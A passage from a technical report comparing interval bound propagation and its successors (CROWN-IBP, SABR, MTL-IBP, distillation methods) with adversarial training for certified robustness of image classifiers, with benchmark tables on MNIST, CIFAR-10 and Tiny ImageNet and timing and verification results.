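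Shi's group also addressed the cause by choosing smaller starting weights that make the growth factor exactly 1, normalizing the values at every layer, and penalizing wide bounds early in training. This gave 34.97% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 after 160 passes through the data. Gowal's group needed 3,200 passes to reach 32.04%, and a run of 350 passes reached only 28.30%.

The κ schedule matters too, although some later studies dropped it. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) searched automatically for good training settings and found that IBP gave better combinations of clean and certified accuracy when the clean loss had more weight than in recent work.

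### Why training makes the bounds tight

IBP training changes a network in ways that adversarial training does not. In the copying network, the output is always 0, so PGD can't raise the loss, and adversarial training provides no incentive to change the two paths. The IBP loss does depend on them, because they widen the interval. Halving both second-layer weights leaves the output at 0 but shrinks the interval from ±0.2 to ±0.1. IBP training therefore tends to remove paths that cancel each other out.

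Mao and colleagues prove that, for two layers without activation functions, IBP is exact for every box only if no such cancellation remains, meaning that all the paths from any given input to any given output have the same sign. They also prove, under some assumptions about the weights, that to a first approximation, reducing the part of the IBP loss caused by the box never lowers tightness.

On CIFAR-10, the PGD-trained networks had a tightness of 0.001 at ε = 2/255 and 0.007 at ε = 8/255, so IBP's intervals were hundreds of times too wide. After IBP training, the same design had a tightness of 0.803 and 0.977 at the same radii. For ReLU networks, these figures describe very small boxes around each image, but in a check on a small MNIST network, using them for larger boxes gave an error of only about 2% at ε = 0.1.

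Training can also narrow the intervals by switching units off. If the upper bound on a ReLU's input is below zero, its output is always 0 and adds no width. Shi and colleagues found that IBP training favours inactive units, and that having too many of them limits what the network can learn. Tightening the bounds this way therefore contributes to the network's lower clean accuracy.

### Certifying the finished network

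Even after IBP training, IBP can fail to certify some robust images, so researchers often use a complete verifier for the final score. Gowal and colleagues also used one to make comparisons fair, because a network trained with one bounding method is usually easiest to certify with that same method.

A complete verifier divides the problem into cases. For a network that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) with x between −1 and 1, IBP bounds each term between 0 and 1, and therefore the output between 0 and 2. If the verifier treats positive and negative x separately, one term is zero in each case and the other is at most 1, which proves that the output never exceeds 1.

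In a larger network, the verifier considers on and off as separate cases for each unstable unit, meaning a ReLU whose input interval includes both positive and negative values. Once every unit is fixed as on or off, the network is affine within that case, and the verifier can calculate the lowest margin exactly. It often stops much earlier because rough bounds are enough to rule out many cases together. At worst, each unstable unit doubles the number of cases, so 20 of them produce about a million.

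IBP training also helps here because it leaves fewer unstable units. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, Mao and colleagues estimated that an IBP-trained network had about a third as many unstable units as a network trained with EDAC, an improved form of adversarial training.

The table compares the certified accuracy of Gowal and colleagues' IBP-trained networks when verified with IBP alone and with a complete verifier. The accuracies in the tables below are percentages converted from their reported error rates.

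| Test | IBP alone | Complete verifier |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 97.08 | 97.77 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 91.79 | 91.95 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 44.12 | 50.02 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 31.56 | 32.04 |

IBP alone is nearly as good in three of the four tests. It falls 5.9 points short on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, which fits Mao and Müller's finding that training on smaller boxes produces looser bounds.

Some images would take too long to check, so researchers set a time limit. Gowal's group allowed ten minutes per image, then tried a faster but less exact method, and counted the image as attackable if both failed. A timeout can therefore only lower certified accuracy, so the score remains a valid lower bound on true robust accuracy. The effect is often small for networks trained for certification. One small MNIST network had 58 timeouts among 10,000 images at ε = 0.3, which could have lowered its score by at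 most 0.58 percentage points.

For networks trained with PGD, timeouts alone can determine the certified accuracy, which is why *CTBENCH* lists it as approximately zero. If all 10,000 test images timed out at 1,000 seconds each, verification would take one machine about 116 days.

Comparing certified training methods may not require long time limits. Kaulen and colleagues tried fast incomplete checks first when searching for good settings, then ran a complete verifier on the best networks with a limit of 1,000 seconds. When they cut the limit to 100 seconds on CIFAR-10, the Pareto fronts (the best combinations of clean and certified accuracy) stayed the same. For one method that mixes IBP with adversarial training, total verification time at a perturbation size of 2/255 fell from 1,311 hours to 208.

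### The 2018 results

Before Gowal's work, many researchers expected that training for certification would need bounds that are tighter than IBP's and take more computation. The main alternative was a method from Wong, Schmidt and colleagues, which bounds the network's outputs with a relaxed optimization problem. On a small MNIST network, one pass through the training data took 1.5 seconds for ordinary training, 3.5 seconds for IBP, 8.5 seconds for seven-step PGD training and two minutes for Wong and Schmidt's method.

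The table compares certified accuracies. The middle column shows Wong and Schmidt's method as rerun by Gowal's group with the same complete verifier, and the last column shows the best result from earlier papers.

| Test | IBP | Wong and Schmidt's method, rerun | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 97.77 | 96.99 | 96.33 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 91.95 | 73.08 | 80.68 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 50.02 | 50.04 | 53.89 |
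| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 32.04 | 20.79 | 26.67 (at 7.65/255) |

IBP's advantage was largest at the larger radii. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, it only matched the rerun and was 3.9 points behind the published result. At 8/255, Gowal and colleagues emphasize the improvement over Wong and Schmidt's published 21.78%, although another method had already reached 26.67% at a slightly smaller radius. Some of the earlier papers used weaker verifiers, which could make their networks look less robust than they were. The reruns remove that difference, but Wong and Schmidt's method needed too much computation to run on the largest network, so part of IBP's lead comes from needing little enough computation to use with bigger networks.

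Gowal's group also compared IBP with Mądry-style adversarial training. The PGD attack had 200 steps and 10 restarts. The last row uses ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 × 64 pixels.

| Test | IBP, clean | IBP, PGD | IBP, certified | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.94 | 97.89 | 97.77 | 99.41 | 98.66 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.34 | 93.88 | 91.95 | 99.30 | 96.27 |
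| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 70.16 | 54.91 | 50.02 | 84.46 | 57.99 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 49.49 | 34.77 | 32.04 | 79.67 | 24.05 |
| Small ImageNet, 1/255 | 15.96 | 9.12 | 6.13 | 48.48 | 29.97 |

IBP had lower clean accuracy than adversarial training in every test, by less than a point on MNIST but by 30 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. In that CIFAR-10 test, IBP was 10.7 points more accurate under PGD, but the adversarially trained network was weak for its kind. Gowal and colleagues acknowledge that the result holds only for the network sizes they tried. Against a shorter attack of 20 steps, their IBP network had 39.9% accuracy, while Mądry's published adversarially trained network had 47.04%.

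The ImageNet network was the first with a meaningful certificate on that dataset, even in reduced form. It had 1.8 million hidden units, about eight times as many as Gowal's large CIFAR-10 network, and a complete verifier was too slow for it. The certified 6.13% therefore comes from IBP alone, and the true robust accuracy could be as high as the 9.12% measured under PGD. The certified figure is far above the 0.1% expected from guessing among a thousand classes. But an ordinary network of this kind classified 51.16% of the clean images correctly, more than three times as many as the IBP network.

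## How have later training methods reduced the clean-accuracy cost of interval bounds?

Most later methods combine IBP with adversarial training, using intervals that cover a smaller box, pass through fewer layers or have less weight in the loss. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the best of these networks have clean accuracy about 10 points higher than IBP networks, and their certified accuracy is also higher. At 8/255, the improvement is much smaller.

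### CROWN-IBP

CROWN-IBP (2020), an early improvement, uses intervals for the hidden layers but bounds the final output with linear functions of the input. These functions keep some of the dependence between values that IBP ignores.

Suppose a network computes y = ReLU(x) − x/2, with x between −1 and 1. The true maximum is 0.5. IBP allows ReLU(x) to be 1 while −x/2 is 0.5, so its upper bound is 1.5. But ReLU(x) is never above the line (x + 1)/2 over this range, so y is at most (x + 1)/2 − x/2. The x terms cancel, leaving the exact bound of 0.5.

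During training, CROWN-IBP gradually moves from these linear bounds to plain IBP. Kaulen and colleagues found that the linear bounds should keep more weight at the end of training for a radius of 2/255 than for 8/255, where they should keep almost none.

Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Certified Training* that training with the least precise bounds has given the highest certified accuracies. Earlier work attributes this to tighter bounds making the loss harder to minimize. Müller and colleagues therefore kept IBP's intervals but computed them over a smaller box of inputs.

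### SABR

Their method, SABR (Small Adversarial Bounding Regions), computes the loss for each training image in four steps:

1. Run PGD to find a point in the box with a high loss.
2. Choose a smaller radius τ = λε, where λ is between 0 and 1.
3. Move the point inwards if necessary, so that a box of radius τ around it fits inside the original box.
4. Run IBP on the small box and compute the loss at its worst-case logits.

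In the two-input example with ε = 0.1, PGD ends at (0.4, 0.6). If λ is 0.2, the small box has radius 0.02 and its centre moves to (0.42, 0.58). The small box covers 4% of the original box's area, but it contains the worst point, so the lowest score inside it is still −0.10. In the copying network, whose output is always 0, the same λ shrinks IBP's interval from ±0.2 to ±0.04.

In deep networks, shrinking the box usually shrinks the intervals more than proportionally. For example, if the input to a ReLU is centred on −1, a half-width of 0.5 keeps the unit off, so the output interval has zero width. A half-width of 2 lets the input reach 1, so the output interval runs from 0 to 1. Müller and colleagues prove that the average interval width grows faster than linearly with the size of the box when ReLU inputs are more often negative than positive, as they are in trained networks.

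The SABR loss can be lower than the worst-case loss over the original box, because a worse point may lie outside the small box. The certificates are still valid, since the verifier checks the whole original box after training.

On CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 2/255, SABR reached 79.24% clean and 62.84% certified accuracy, compared with 66.84% and 52.85% for the best earlier IBP network. Part of the reason is that SABR deactivates fewer ReLUs than IBP does. On unaltered images, 35.9% of the ReLUs in a SABR network were active, compared with 26.2% for IBP and 36.5% for PGD training. But only 3.7% of SABR's ReLUs were unstable over the whole perturbation box, compared with 65.5% after PGD training, so a complete verifier has far fewer cases to consider.

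SABR's advantage at 2/255 depends on that verifier. Kaulen and colleagues retrained networks with the published settings and checked them with CROWN, a faster but incomplete method. CROWN certified 46.29% of test images for SABR and 53.21% for IBP. The verifier mattered much less at 8/255, where CROWN certified 34.47% for SABR and 33.63% for IBP.

### TAPS and MTL-IBP

*TAPS* (2023) introduced a method of the same name that splits the network in two. IBP passes the input box through the first layers, which gives an interval for each hidden value at the split. PGD then searches within those intervals for the hidden values that cause the highest loss in the remaining layers. IBP overestimates the worst-case loss and PGD tends to underestimate it, so the two errors partly cancel. A gradient connector allows both parts to be trained together.

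If the copying network is split before the copying step, PGD searches over actual values of x and correctly finds that the output never changes. With the split just after that step, PGD can vary the two copies independently and reaches −0.2, the same false result as IBP. A related method, STAPS, starts from SABR's small box.

MTL-IBP is simpler. It computes the loss at a PGD example and the IBP loss for the full box, then takes a weighted average:

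(1 − α) · (loss at the PGD example) + α · (IBP loss)

This resembles Gowal's combined loss, but with a PGD example in place of the clean image. If the PGD loss is 0.4, the IBP loss is 4 and α is 0.05, the combined loss is 0.58. The true worst-case loss lies between the PGD loss and the IBP loss, so for each image some value of α makes the combined loss equal to it. That value differs between images and takes a lot of computation to find, so researchers choose one α for the whole dataset by trial and error.

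SABR and MTL-IBP each have a parameter that moves them from adversarial training at 0 to IBP training at 1. When SABR's λ is 0, its box is a single PGD example. When λ is 1, the small box must be centred on the original image to fit, so SABR bounds the full box as IBP does. In MTL-IBP, setting α to 0 removes the IBP loss and setting it to 1 removes the PGD loss. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) call losses with this property expressive in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*. TAPS can approach both extremes by moving the split, but only in steps of whole layers.

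### Comparing the methods with equal tuning

Some training methods can be tuned to favour either clean or certified accuracy, so comparing one network from each is unfair, because differences in their results may reflect the settings rather than the methods. Kaulen and colleagues therefore compared Pareto fronts of clean and certified accuracy for IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP.

For each method and benchmark, they ran three searches of 100 training trials each. Each search used the results so far to predict which settings would improve the front. The searches covered λ, α, the PGD attack strength and the training ε, as well as general settings like the learning rate. All four methods used the same seven-layer network.

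The table compares published results with networks that Kaulen's group selected from its fronts. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in percent. The group chose the first retuned network to compare with the earlier paper and the second to compare with *CTBENCH*.

| Test | Method | Earlier paper | *CTBENCH* | Retuned, first | Retuned, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 66.84 / 52.85 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 71.40 / 55.54 | 69.18 / 55.99 |
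| | CROWN-IBP | 71.52 / 53.97 | 67.60 / 57.11 | 76.78 / 59.86 | 76.33 / 60.94 |
| | SABR | 79.24 / 62.84 | 77.86 / 63.61 | 81.96 / 64.11 | 80.15 / 64.44 |
| | MTL-IBP | 80.11 / 63.24 | 78.82 / 64.41 | 79.95 / 63.99 | 79.87 / 64.54 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.94 / 34.97 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 52.59 / 35.09 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 46.29 / 33.38 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 55.11 / 33.77 | 52.47 / 34.41 |
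| | SABR | 52.38 / 35.13 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 54.93 / 34.96 | 56.06 / 34.26 |
| | MTL-IBP | 53.35 / 35.44 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 55.29 / 34.49 | 54.18 / 35.27 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 25.92 / 17.87 | 26.77 / 19.82 | 34.24 / 20.79 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 25.62 / 17.93 | 28.44 / 22.14 | 32.38 / 20.71 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| | SABR | 28.85 / 20.46 | 30.58 / 20.96 | 40.61 / 28.86 | 42.10 / 27.42 |
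| | MTL-IBP | 37.56 / 26.09 | 35.97 / 27.73 | 39.80 / 30.45 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

Researchers had under-tuned the older methods. At 2/255, retuned CROWN-IBP had 8.7 points more clean accuracy and 3.8 points more certified accuracy than *CTBENCH* reported. Under-tuning had also affected SABR on Tiny ImageNet, where *CTBENCH* reported certified accuracy 6.8 points below that of MTL-IBP. After retuning, the gap in the table is between 1.6 and 3.3 points, and SABR has the higher clean accuracy.

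The newer methods still have an advantage at small radii. At 2/255, the first retuned SABR network beats the first retuned IBP network by 10.6 points in clean accuracy and 8.6 points in certified accuracy. SABR tends to give the highest clean accuracy and MTL-IBP the highest certified accuracy, although their best certified accuracies at 2/255 differ by only 0.1 points.

Progress at 8/255 has stalled. Retuned IBP certifies 35.35% of test images, only 3.3 points more than Gowal's group managed in 2018 and slightly more than any other retuned network in the table. Newer methods can offer higher clean accuracy, but SABR, which gains 3.5 points over the first IBP network, loses 0.8 points of certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues write that IBP and CROWN-IBP do best at this radius when clean accuracy matters most, but in their table SABR and MTL-IBP have the best results among the networks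 with high clean accuracy. The differences are too small for either ranking to be reliable.

SortNet, a different network design that limits how far a change in the input can move the output, did better at 8/255, with 54.84% clean and 40.39% certified accuracy in the comparison by Müller and colleagues. At 2/255 it was well behind SABR, with 67.72% clean and 56.94% certified accuracy.

All the retuned figures are probably somewhat too high. Kaulen and colleagues followed the field's usual practice of choosing settings by their results on the test images, which favours settings that happen to suit those images. When they instead chose settings by results on a held-out fifth of the training images, test results were worse for every method at 2/255 and almost always worse at 8/255. Some of that drop could come from training on fewer images, if the held-out images were not returned to the training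 set afterwards.

The results also depend partly on chance, because the search trained each network only once and kept the best. When Kaulen's group repeated the training with three random seeds, the standard deviation reached 0.5 points, and some networks no longer belonged on the front. Differences of half a point in the table therefore mean little.

### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

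Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, replaced the PGD loss in MTL-IBP with a comparison to a second network. Their method, AD-CERT, first trains a teacher with PGD. It then trains a student of the same design with the loss

(1 − α) · KL( teacher on the clean image ‖ student on the attacked image ) + α · (IBP loss)

The student learns to match the teacher's clean-image probabilities even when its own input is attacked. The usual loss keeps falling as the correct class's logit moves further ahead of the others, but the teacher's probabilities set a finite target for the gap. If the teacher gives "dog" a probability of 0.7 and "cat" 0.2, the student's best gap between those logits is ln(0.7/0.2), or about 1.25. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the loss smoother, which could make it easier to combine with IBP.

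On CIFAR-10, AD-CERT reached 79.21% clean and 65.08% certified accuracy at 2/255, and 53.69% and 35.84% at 8/255. On Tiny ImageNet, it reached 40.06% and 28.19%. Melis and colleagues describe these certified accuracies as the best so far for ReLU networks, but compared them mostly with *CTBENCH*. Compared with Kaulen's retuned MTL-IBP, AD-CERT's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is about half a point higher and its clean accuracy about half a point lower. On Tiny ImageNet, its certified accuracy is 2.5 points lower at nearly the same clean accuracy. AD-CERT might also improve with a broader search, so these figures don't establish which loss is better.

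An earlier distillation method, CC-DIST, makes the student match the teacher's internal features instead of its probabilities. Its published results at 2/255 are 81.55% clean accuracy and 64.60% certified accuracy. When Melis and colleagues trained it with their own teacher and AD-CERT's settings, its certified accuracy was 59.80%, while AD-CERT reached 65.20%. They acknowledge that more tuning of CC-DIST and its teacher could narrow this gap.

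Distillation does not remove the cost of certification. At 8/255, the student's clean accuracy was still almost 20 points below its teacher's.

### Using certified losses without certificates

De Palma and colleagues used the same losses to make networks harder to attack, whether or not a verifier could certify them. One-step adversarial training takes little compute but is prone to catastrophic overfitting, in which a network suddenly loses its resistance to PGD. Networks with this problem also tend to have very loose interval bounds, so the group tested whether tightening the bounds would prevent the overfitting.

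MTL-IBP was hard to tune on the deep network that researchers usually use for this problem. Before training, the network's IBP loss was more than ten billion times as large as that of the shallower networks in the study. The group therefore relied more on Exp-IBP, which multiplies powers of the two losses:

(loss at the attacked image)^(1 − α) · (IBP loss)^α

If the first loss is 1, the IBP loss is 10¹⁰ and α is 0.1, MTL-IBP gives about a billion while Exp-IBP gives 10. The group also proposed ForwAbs, which penalizes the width of the output interval when the ReLUs are ignored. It requires one extra pass through the network, while IBP needs about two.

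All three methods could prevent catastrophic overfitting on CIFAR-10, even at a perturbation radius of 24/255. In a longer training run with a seven-layer network at that radius, the one-step method N-FGSM alone reached 0.23% accuracy under AutoAttack. Adding ForwAbs raised this to 14.39%, close to the 15.14% from ten-step PGD training. Pure IBP had the highest accuracy, at 16.73%.

These results are modest, given that guessing among ten classes would give 10%. At the more common radius of 8/255, pure IBP had 29.43% accuracy and ten-step PGD training had 40.14%. PGD training also did better on CIFAR-100 at 24/255, with 6.15% against 3.78% for IBP and 4.31% for ForwAbs. Tuning for robustness alone lowered clean accuracy considerably. Certified losses therefore help stabilize low-compute adversarial training at large radii, but they don't generally replace PGD training.

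### Certifying networks that use rounded arithmetic

*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) extends IBP to some recurrent sequence models. The resulting certificates hold no matter how many times a perturbed passage repeats before the input.

Interval bound propagation has also been extended to quantized networks, which links two of the defences in this comparison. Many devices run networks in low-precision integer arithmetic to save time and energy. A certificate for the original network may not hold after this conversion, because rounding can create new adversarial examples. *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2022) therefore includes the rounding in both training and certification.

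The method rounds both ends of every interval, as IBP did for the two-input classifier with rounded inputs. When computing gradients for training, it treats rounding as the identity function, as BPDA attacks do.

Lechner and colleagues also built a complete verifier. It first tries to certify the whole box with IBP. If this fails, it uses PGD to look for an adversarial example, and if it finds none, it splits the box in half and repeats the process on each part. The search must eventually end because a box contains only finitely many integer inputs, but they stopped it after 20 seconds per image. Within that limit, splitting boxes settled few extra cases. On Fashion-MNIST at a radius of 4, splitting reduced the share of undecided images from 19.23% to 18.51%.

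The table shows their results for 8-bit networks, in percent. The radii are in integer pixel steps, so a radius of 4 is about 4/255, much smaller than the usual radii for MNIST.

| Dataset | Clean | Certified, radius 1 | Certified, radius 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2 | 98.8 | 95.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.3 | 80.0 | 59.8 |

The best earlier certified accuracies at a radius of 4 were 53% and 36%, for smaller networks trained without this method. The certificates here rule out gradient masking, which a PGD test of a quantized network cannot do.

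The method did not carry over well to CIFAR-10. Depending on the strength of weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the network had either 83.1% clean accuracy and no certified robustness, or 30.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy at a radius of 4. Lechner and colleagues traced the failure to the limited range of integer arithmetic. The ends of wide intervals hit the largest or smallest number the format can represent, where the gradient is zero, so training stalls for much the same reason that PGD does on a quantized network.

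Rounding moves each weight by at most half a quantization step, so instead of simulating it, Xu and Singh (2025), in *Compression Aware Certified Training*, train with the SABR loss under the most damaging small weight change they can find. This prepares the network for several levels of precision at once, but certifying the rounded network still requires checking that network itself.

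## Which defence does best on the same network?

Adversarial training does best unless the user needs a proof of robustness. On one seven-layer network, EDAC, an improved form of adversarial training, had higher clean and robust accuracy than IBP and MTL-IBP in all five tests. Only the networks trained with interval bounds had useful certificates of robustness. The experiment didn't include gradient quantization, so results for that defence have to come from other studies.

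### Five tests on one network

Mao and colleagues trained CNN7, a network with seven convolutional and linear layers and more than 10 million weights, for their benchmark *CTBENCH*. They tuned each method's settings separately. EDAC uses an extra gradient step to create adversarial examples for which the network's predictions are less certain.

The table shows accuracy in percent. The change in clean accuracy is the difference in points from ordinary training on the same dataset.

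| Test | Training | Clean | Change in clean | Robust | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.50 | | | |
| MNIST, 0.1 | PGD | 99.47 | −0.03 | 98.97 | ≈ 0 |
| | EDAC | 99.58 | +0.08 | 98.95 | ≈ 0 |
| | IBP | 98.87 | −0.63 | 98.27 | 98.26 |
| | MTL-IBP | 99.18 | −0.32 | 98.44 | 98.37 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | PGD | 99.43 | −0.07 | 93.83 | ≈ 0 |
| | EDAC | 99.51 | +0.01 | 95.02 | ≈ 0 |
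| | IBP | 98.54 | −0.96 | 94.30 | 93.80 |
| | MTL-IBP | 98.74 | −0.76 | 94.55 | 93.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 91.27 | | | |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | PGD | 88.67 | −2.60 | 72.41 | ≈ 0 |
| | EDAC | 89.18 | −2.09 | 72.42 | ≈ 0 |
| | IBP | 67.49 | −23.78 | 56.10 | 55.99 |
| | MTL-IBP | 78.82 | −12.45 | 67.69 | 64.41 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD | 78.71 | −12.56 | 35.93 | ≈ 0 |
| | EDAC | 78.95 | −12.32 | 42.48 | ≈ 0 |
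| | IBP | 48.51 | −42.76 | 35.48 | 35.28 |
| | MTL-IBP | 54.28 | −36.99 | 36.02 | 35.41 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Ordinary | 47.96 | | | |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | PGD | 46.78 | −1.18 | 33.16 | ≈ 0 |
| | EDAC | 46.79 | −1.17 | 33.16 | ≈ 0 |
| | IBP | 26.77 | −21.19 | 19.84 | 19.82 |
| | MTL-IBP | 35.97 | −11.99 | 28.49 | 27.73 |

The benchmark doesn't give robust accuracy for ordinary training, but Mądry's ordinary CIFAR-10 networks had less than 4% under PGD at 8/255.

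On MNIST, every method lowers clean accuracy by less than a point. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, IBP lowers it by at least 21 points, while PGD training lowers it by between 1 and 13.

### Why the ranking depends on ε

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the PGD-trained network is 21.2 points more accurate than the IBP network on clean images. The attack lowers its accuracy by 16.3 points and the IBP network's by 11.4, leaving it about 16 points ahead. At 8/255, the PGD-trained network is 30.2 points more accurate on clean images, but the attack lowers its accuracy by 42.8 points and the IBP network's by only 13.0, which reduces its lead to less than half a point.

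An IBP-trained network classifies fewer clean images correctly than a PGD-trained one, but an attack changes fewer of its correct answers. This advantage grows with ε, because the PGD-trained network loses more accuracy as attacks get stronger. IBP therefore does worst, relative to PGD training, at small ε on hard datasets.

MTL-IBP is a reasonable compromise at 2/255, where it loses about half as much clean accuracy as IBP and its accuracy under attack comes within 5 points of PGD training's. At 8/255, its clean accuracy is 5.8 points higher than IBP's, but their robust accuracies are almost the same.

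Mao and colleagues point out that certified training can beat PGD training at large radii. Their CIFAR-10 example is SABR, with 36.11% robust accuracy against 35.93% for PGD training. That difference is too small to mean anything, since SABR's certified accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.62 points across three training runs. The MNIST result at radius 0.3 is firmer. MTL-IBP's certified accuracy of 93.90% is a lower bound on its true robust accuracy, and the PGD-trained network's 93.83% under attack is an upper bound, so the MTL-IBP network must be slightly more robust.

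EDAC still has the highest robust accuracy of the four methods in both tests. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, it beats PGD training by 6.6 points without losing clean accuracy. The near-tie between adversarial training and IBP at that radius therefore applies only to plain PGD training.

### When the user needs a proof

The near-zero certified accuracies of the PGD and EDAC networks reflect timeouts on ten test images, and a timeout doesn't show that an image can be attacked successfully. Even if the verifier could certify a quarter of all images within the time limit, it would have about a 6% chance of certifying none of ten chosen at random.

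Even so, nobody could rely on these networks for proofs of robustness, which leaves the interval-bound methods. With a complete verifier, MTL-IBP does better than IBP on CIFAR-10. Its certified accuracy is 8.4 points higher at 2/255 and about the same at 8/255, where its clean accuracy is higher.

A different defence does best if the verification has to be fast. The table shows the certified accuracy, in percent, of the two CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 with three verifiers that need increasing amounts of compute.

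| Training | IBP bounds only | CROWN-IBP bounds | Complete verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22 | 54.57 | 55.99 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62 | 23.31 | 64.41 |

The complete verifier took an average of about 27 seconds per test image for MTL-IBP, so a user who wants a certificate for each new image as it arrives might have time only for the fastest check. IBP is far better under that check, despite its lower clean accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues argue that researchers should aim for networks that are quick to verify, instead of using ever longer time limits to certify a few more images.

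### Training and certification time

Mao and colleagues also recorded how long each network took to train and certify on a single graphics processor. These are their times, converted to hours. They used one processor model for MNIST and CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and another for the other two tests, so times are comparable only within a row.

| Test | PGD, training | EDAC, training | IBP, training | MTL-IBP, training | IBP, certification | MTL-IBP, certification |
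|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 4.2 | 8.6 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 3.1 | 6.1 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 8.9 | 12 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 7.8 | 36 | 3.3 | 10 | 36 | 75 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 18 | 36 | 3.1 | 6.1 | 5.3 | 16 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 28 | 56 | 19 | 42 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

IBP was the fastest to train in every test. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, training and certifying the IBP network took less than half as long as PGD training alone. At 2/255, training and certification took five times as long as PGD training, and certification accounted for almost all of that time.

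PGD training looks slower here than it usually is because the benchmark starts each attack three times, which means 30 attack steps per batch at 8/255. Mao and colleagues estimate that PGD training then takes 31 times as long as ordinary training, and IBP twice as long. The measured gap between PGD training and IBP was only about sixfold. With a single start, PGD training would take about 11 times as long as ordinary training, so IBP would still be clearly faster.

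### How far to trust the robust accuracies

In the benchmark, Mao and colleagues tested the PGD and EDAC networks with AutoAttack, and the interval-bound networks with PGD followed by the complete verifier's search for adversarial examples. They consider the two methods about equally strong, with the second slightly stronger on the interval-bound networks.

The choice of attack hardly matters for IBP, because its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is at most 0.2 points below its robust accuracy, and no attack could lower the result by more than that. A stronger attack could lower MTL-IBP's result at 2/255 by up to 3.3 points. The PGD and EDAC networks have no certified lower bound, so their results depend on AutoAttack finding nearly all the adversarial examples. AutoAttack has a good record on adversarially trained networks, and a weak attack is unlikely to explain PGD training's 16-point lead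 over IBP at 2/255, but it could easily explain a lead of half a point at 8/255.

The tuning also favours certified accuracy. Giving more weight to MTL-IBP's PGD loss raises clean accuracy but eventually makes the network much harder to certify. De Palma and colleagues stress that tuning such methods for robust accuracy instead can matter in practice, so *CTBENCH* may understate how well MTL-IBP does when nobody needs a certificate. The reported loss of clean accuracy from IBP is also slightly too high, since Kaulen's retuning recovered about 2 points on CIFAR-10 without lowering certified accuracy.

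Three training runs of IBP at 2/255 give a sense of how much results vary between runs. They averaged 66.85% clean and 55.32% certified accuracy, both about 0.7 points below the figures in the main table. Mao and colleagues don't report repeated runs for PGD or EDAC.

### What happens on a deeper network

CNN7 is the usual network for certified training, but results on it are a poor guide to what adversarial training can achieve. EDAC's 42.48% robust accuracy at 8/255 is far below the 75.28% of the record model in Bunzel's catalogue. The methods need to be compared on another shared network to see whether their ranking holds beyond CNN7.

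Jung and Szyller (2026) partly answer this question in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*. They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with PGD training, TRADES, MART (a variant that emphasizes misclassified images) and CROWN-IBP. The attack is PGD with 20 steps, and the figures are in percent.

| Training | Clean | PGD | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 84.22 | 49.43 | |
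| TRADES | 82.29 | 50.83 | |
| MART | 81.91 | 52.99 | |
| CROWN-IBP | 35.94 | about 30.6 | 25.82 |

The paper gives CROWN-IBP's robust accuracy as 25.82%. This is probably certified accuracy, because PGD succeeded on 14.80% of the correctly classified images, which would put accuracy under PGD at about 30.6%.

On CNN7, CROWN-IBP was 30 points behind PGD training on clean images and 3 points behind under attack. On the deeper ResNet-18, PGD training did better and CROWN-IBP did worse, which widened the gaps to 48 and 19 points. The near-tie under attack at 8/255 on CNN7 may therefore be due as much to the network as to the defences.

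This is weaker evidence than *CTBENCH* provides, because Jung and Szyller did not try to find the best settings for CROWN-IBP. They also certified images with CROWN-IBP's own incomplete bounds and attacked with 20-step PGD, which is weaker than AutoAttack. Better tuning would probably narrow the gap, but it would have to recover a lot of accuracy to close it.

Larger networks don't consistently help certified training, even within the CNN7 family. Kaulen and colleagues tested narrower, wider, shallower and deeper versions on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The wide version generally did very well, but a five-layer network also gave some of the best combinations of clean and certified accuracy for MTL-IBP and CROWN-IBP. They limited verification to 300 seconds per image, which may have favoured the smaller networks.

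### The canary audit

A new kind of robustness audit starts from the ResNet-18s and covers adversarial training, CROWN-IBP and randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. It doesn't cover plain IBP or quantization, so we can't use it to rank the three defences compared in this report.

A canary is a training image with a deliberately wrong label. Jung and Szyller chose 500 images that seemed close to a decision boundary and relabelled each with the class that a reference network ranked second. After training, they kept the canaries for which the network had learned the wrong label. They used PGD to search for a change to each image, of up to 8/255, that would make the network give the original label.

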